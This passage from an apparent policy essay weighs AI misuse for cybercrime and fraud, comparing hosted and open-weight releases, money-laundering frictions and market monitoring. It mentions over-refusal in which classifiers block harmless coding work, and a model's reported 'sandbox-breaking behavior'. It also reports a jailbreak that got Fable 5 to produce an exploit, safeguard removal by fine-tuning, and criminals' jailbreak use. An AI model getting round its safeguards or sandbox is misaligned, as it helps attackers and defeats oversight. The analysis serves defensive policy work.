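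| withdraw the model? | Yes | Yes | No |

Anthropic had to use several of these powers in June 2026, soon after it released its model Fable 5 to the public. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, provide an exploit. The US government responded with export controls on Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both worldwide. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the government lifted the controls after 19 days. Both models returned on 1 July. Fable 5 had a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests, which Anthropic says stops the jailbreak more than 99% of the time.

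The correction had drawbacks for legitimate users. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before, and defenders lost access to both models for nearly three weeks. In an open letter summarised by Tech Jacks Solutions, security experts objected that the order took tools away from defenders while attackers with open-weight models faced no restriction.

Nobody could have corrected an open-weight release this way. The developer can ask download sites to remove the files, but it can't recall copies people already have.

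Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a hosted one. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. Simple arithmetic supports their conclusion, since a hosted model whose safeguards stop 80% of attempted misuse can have five times the misuse potential of an open-weight model and still cause the same harm.

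Safeguards inside an open-weight model are easy to remove. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. One skilled team can also publish a version without safeguards for beginners to use. Removing dangerous material from the training data is more durable, but it is probably a poor fit for cybercrime because much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming knowledge.

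The largest open-weight models also require expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to be the main risk at the frontier. Such a group could sell access to others, but the buyers would again have to trust a stranger.

Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered it more widely as a hosted model, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still fix them. But a few weeks of hosted use may reveal little about crimes that take a year to develop, and publishing the weights is still irreversible.

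The form of release therefore determines which frictions a developer can count on. If the developer hosts the model, it can use today's estimates of the frictions and tighten the safeguards if those estimates turn out to be wrong. Before releasing an open-weight model, it needs to consider how weak the frictions might become while people still find the model useful. In the example where sellers cheat 80% of buyers, the release adds 300 thefts a month when there are enough mule accounts for 500 thefts a month. If the number of accounts doubles the following year, the release adds 700 a month. Better open-weight models may replace this one before then, but they would make the same thefts possible.

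### Safeguards as a friction

Like other frictions, safeguards make misuse slower, more expensive and less reliable, but not impossible. Hughes and colleagues found signs of this on criminal forums. Members had early successes with jailbreaks, but after late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Some switched to slower and weaker open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the developer can't fix it. By 2026, jailbreaks for mainstream models had become more elaborate.

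Short-lived jailbreaks are a much bigger problem for criminals who need a model every day than for those who need it once. Suppose a jailbreak takes ten hours to find. Someone who needs the model for a single afternoon spends ten hours, however long the jailbreak lasts. A business that needs it every day spends about 40 hours a year finding four jailbreaks if each lasts three months, and 730 hours finding 73 if each lasts five days. This fits the conclusion of Hughes and colleagues that safeguards hinder large-scale use but don't deter motivated attackers.

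Quick fixes make jailbreaks difficult to sell as well as to use. Criminals could buy jailbreaks from a specialist instead of each finding their own, but a buyer can't tell whether a jailbreak will still work tomorrow, and the more people use it, the sooner the developer is likely to notice.

People have good reason to keep quiet about a jailbreak that works, so the forum posts are better evidence that safeguards frustrate beginners than that they frustrate organised groups.

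Hughes and colleagues suggest that prices could measure how well some safeguards work. If image generators reliably refuse to make fake nude images, people who know a way around the refusals can charge for their services. If any free app will make the images, the price should fall towards zero. Researchers could track the price over time, although it would also fall if sellers competed harder or if open-weight image models became cheaper to run. One seller charged only $1 in 2023, which suggests that a skill barrier may do little to protect victims when customers can buy the images from someone who has the skill.

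### What attackers use instead

Safeguards on a hosted model can prevent only the harm that attackers couldn't cause by other means. Martin reported that the attackers in the NCSC's November warning were using cheap open-weight models or illegal resellers. A reseller's customers still face the model's refusals, but someone with an open-weight model can remove those refusals and has no account to lose.

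Suppose an attacker succeeds against four targets in 100 without AI, nine with the best open-weight model, and 12 with a hosted model that never refuses. Perfect safeguards on the hosted model would prevent three of the eight successes that AI adds, because the attacker could still use the open-weight model. If a new open-weight model raised the attacker's successes from nine to 11, the same safeguards would prevent only one.

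Because attackers have alternatives, developers of hosted models can argue for looser safeguards. The availability of alternatives is also a reason for caution about releasing powerful open-weight models, since each one makes every other company's safeguards less useful. The two arguments apply to different companies, and a company that relaxes its safeguards can't control how good the alternatives become.

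The size of the gap depends on the task. An open-weight model may be good enough to write scam messages but still be much worse at finding new flaws in well-defended software.

### How developers define a dangerous cyber capability

AI companies publish frameworks for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The 2025 versions took different approaches to cyberattacks, but companies revise these frameworks, so the rules may have changed.

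OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 put a model in its "High" category if it removed existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 referred to uplift in high-impact attacks that would add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold for them.

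The bottlenecks in OpenAI's definition are in carrying out the attack, so a model could cross the threshold without making stolen money any easier to collect. That threshold is sensible for espionage or a destructive worm, but for theft it could lead a company to overestimate the harm.

Google DeepMind's wording refers to harm, so in principle it covers everything that happens between a break-in and a victim's loss. But the tests that Rodriguez and colleagues designed at the company end when data leaves the victim's network, so they don't measure what happens after that.

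Tse and colleagues go furthest in considering obstacles outside the model. They would set a threshold by jointly considering where the model will run, who might misuse it, what it makes possible, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model could be acceptable one year and too dangerous in another if defences got worse. Their examples of resilience include public education, better cyber defences and checks on DNA orders. A bank's power to reverse payments would fit too. But they leave the overall decision to judgement rather than a formula, so two developers could apply the framework to the same model and disagree.

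A threshold based only on capability is practical because developers can test a model against it before release. They have no such test for how many money mules will be available next year. A capability threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide when a model needs closer study, and evidence about frictions can then help decide which safeguards it needs.

### One model released in two forms

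On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable's strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology let the company offer it to everyone. Organisations can apply for Mythos to do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

Anthropic was more cautious with the first Mythos model. It gave about 200 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, amid concern that attackers would exploit flaws before defenders could fix them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, but released a public version less than three months later. The delay gave defenders a head start, but this helped other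 organisations only if they installed the resulting fixes.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research tasks. When it blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This is a good design under the marginal-risk test, because a blocked request gives people nothing new if they could already put the same request to Opus 4.8. The release adds harm only through dangerous requests that the classifier misses and uses that it isn't meant to block.

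Those other uses matter because forum members mostly use Claude for ordinary software such as websites and administrative tools. A classifier that looks for exploits is not designed to block such work. Fable's cyber safeguards therefore mainly address break-ins, where criminals' difficulty in cashing out does little to protect victims. Fraud victims depend much more on their banks for protection. The two kinds of protection complement each other, and a developer can't cite one as a substitute for the other.

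Anthropic also has to decide how many harmless requests to block. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign, and describes an adjustable "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in the previous version, Fable 5.1 scored about five points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a coding benchmark because cyber safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

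In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 did, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. The drop in blocks is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it. Suppose the old version blocked 1,000 requests, of which 100 were dangerous. The 400 that the new version blocks could include all 100 dangerous requests or only 40 of them. Only a separate test with dangerous requests would show which.

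The restricted version is valuable to defenders. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, about 150 more than Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off (81.3%). Published flaws may be easier to find than new ones, but an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 had also roughly doubled the previous version's results in searches of Mozilla's code.

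Business customers can use Mythos without going through the cybersecurity vetting programme if they use it inside Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. Defenders get much of the model's benefit this way, and customers have less freedom to misuse it, although a dishonest one might still try to scan somebody else's code.

Vetting makes an approved organisation's login worth stealing. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic keeps all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, so it could examine what a thief had done with a stolen account. If the organisation took six weeks to notice the theft, records of the earliest requests might already have been deleted.

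Anthropic has also proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. SecurityBrief UK reports that one of the scale's four measures is how much capability the jailbreak adds. This measure applies the idea of marginal risk to safeguard failures. Anthropic argued similarly in June, when it said that the Amazon technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos. But a jailbreak that yields little today can still be a warning that the safeguards would fail against a more harmful request.

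### How far a developer should rely on frictions

If the supply of mule accounts already limits a type of fraud, withholding a model that writes better scam messages prevents few thefts. The harm to honest users is much more certain. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't compare a model's benefits with its risks or measure what people lose when a developer decides not to release it. Defenders can lose a lot. For example, a hospital that isn't allowed to send its data elsewhere may need an open-weight model it can run on its own computers. Restrictions on hosted models also don't stop attackers who no longer use those models.

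But frictions can change faster than a developer expects. Chinese-language laundering networks grew rapidly within a few years, and ARTEX spread within months. Frictions are also hard to measure. For example, there is no reliable figure for the ripper tax. States, harassers and people who want to destroy something hardly face these frictions.

When a developer relies on banks to stop fraud, it earns the revenue from releasing the model, while banks and their customers pay for the extra attacks. These incentives may make the developer too optimistic about how well the banks will cope.

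Developers have the strongest case for relying on a friction when the model can't replace whatever is scarce, the friction protects victims as well as reducing criminals' income, and the developer can tighten its safeguards later. Bank fraud using a hosted model comes close to meeting all three conditions. Ransomware doesn't meet the second, because low payment rates reduce attackers' income but leave victims with most of their losses. The third rules out open-weight models, since the developer can't tighten their safeguards after release.

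A developer can also check whether its decision depends on frictions. In the earlier example, the release adds 300 thefts a month with a shortage of mule accounts and 700 without one. A developer that would accept 1,000 can release the model without knowing how long the shortage will last. If it would accept only 500, it needs either good evidence that the shortage will last or a form of release it can reverse.

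### What to watch after a release

Prices are among the few things outsiders can observe in underground markets, but a price alone can be misleading. Higher cash-out fees might mean that thieves have more money to launder or that police have arrested launderers. Knowing how much money is moving helps distinguish between these explanations.

| | Laundered volume rises | Laundered volume falls |
|---|---|---|
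| **Fees rise** | More stolen money is competing for launderers | Launderers or mules have become scarcer |
| **Fees fall** | Laundering has become easier | There is less stolen money to launder |

If fees and volume both rise after a release, the model may be increasing theft while the difficulty of cashing out still slows that increase. Rising volume with falling fees would be more worrying, because it would mean the friction is weakening. These are the most likely explanations but not the only ones, since supply and demand can change together.

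The price of resold access can show whether account bans work. Fable 5.2 officially costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). A criminal who can easily open an account has no reason to pay a reseller more than that, so resold access above the official price would suggest that bans are keeping some people out, or that buyers will pay extra to stay anonymous. A large discount would suggest that stolen accounts are plentiful or that buyers expect to lose them soon. Genuine sales of Mythos access at a high price would point to demand for what Fable refuses to do. Advertisements are weak evidence of that demand because many offers of AI access are fake.

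Researchers could also record how long jailbreaks keep working. A longer average would be an early sign of weakening safeguards, unless criminals had moved to open-weight models and developers had stopped seeing the jailbreaks.

Ransom payment rates could show whether AI is making extortion more effective. If criminals are successfully using models to search stolen files for compromising material, the share of data theft victims who pay should rise above the 15% that Coveware reported in the second quarter of 2026. A falling rate wouldn't mean that a model release was harmless, because the number of attacks could rise at the same time.

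This monitoring is more useful the longer criminals take to adopt a new model. Dread's banking community took 18 months to mention AI, whereas ARTEX became widespread within a few months. The developer of a hosted model has time to watch for misuse and respond if adoption takes a year. If it takes a week, even a 19-day response like the one in June comes too late for the first victims, so the safeguards have to work on the day of release. Researchers should date adoption from the first confirmed use, because sellers often advertise AI products that don't work.

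For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues suggest watching for misuse of comparable hosted models, monitoring modified versions that people share publicly, and pooling incident reports. These methods can reveal new types of misuse but not how common they are.

Linking a change in these indicators to a particular release requires measurements from before the release. It also helps to compare similar crimes. If a type of fraud that the model should make easier grows by 30% after the release, while a similar type that it shouldn't affect grows by 20%, the release may account for about ten percentage points of the growth. That estimate would be too high if police cracked down on the second type over the same period, and too low if the model made the second type easier too.
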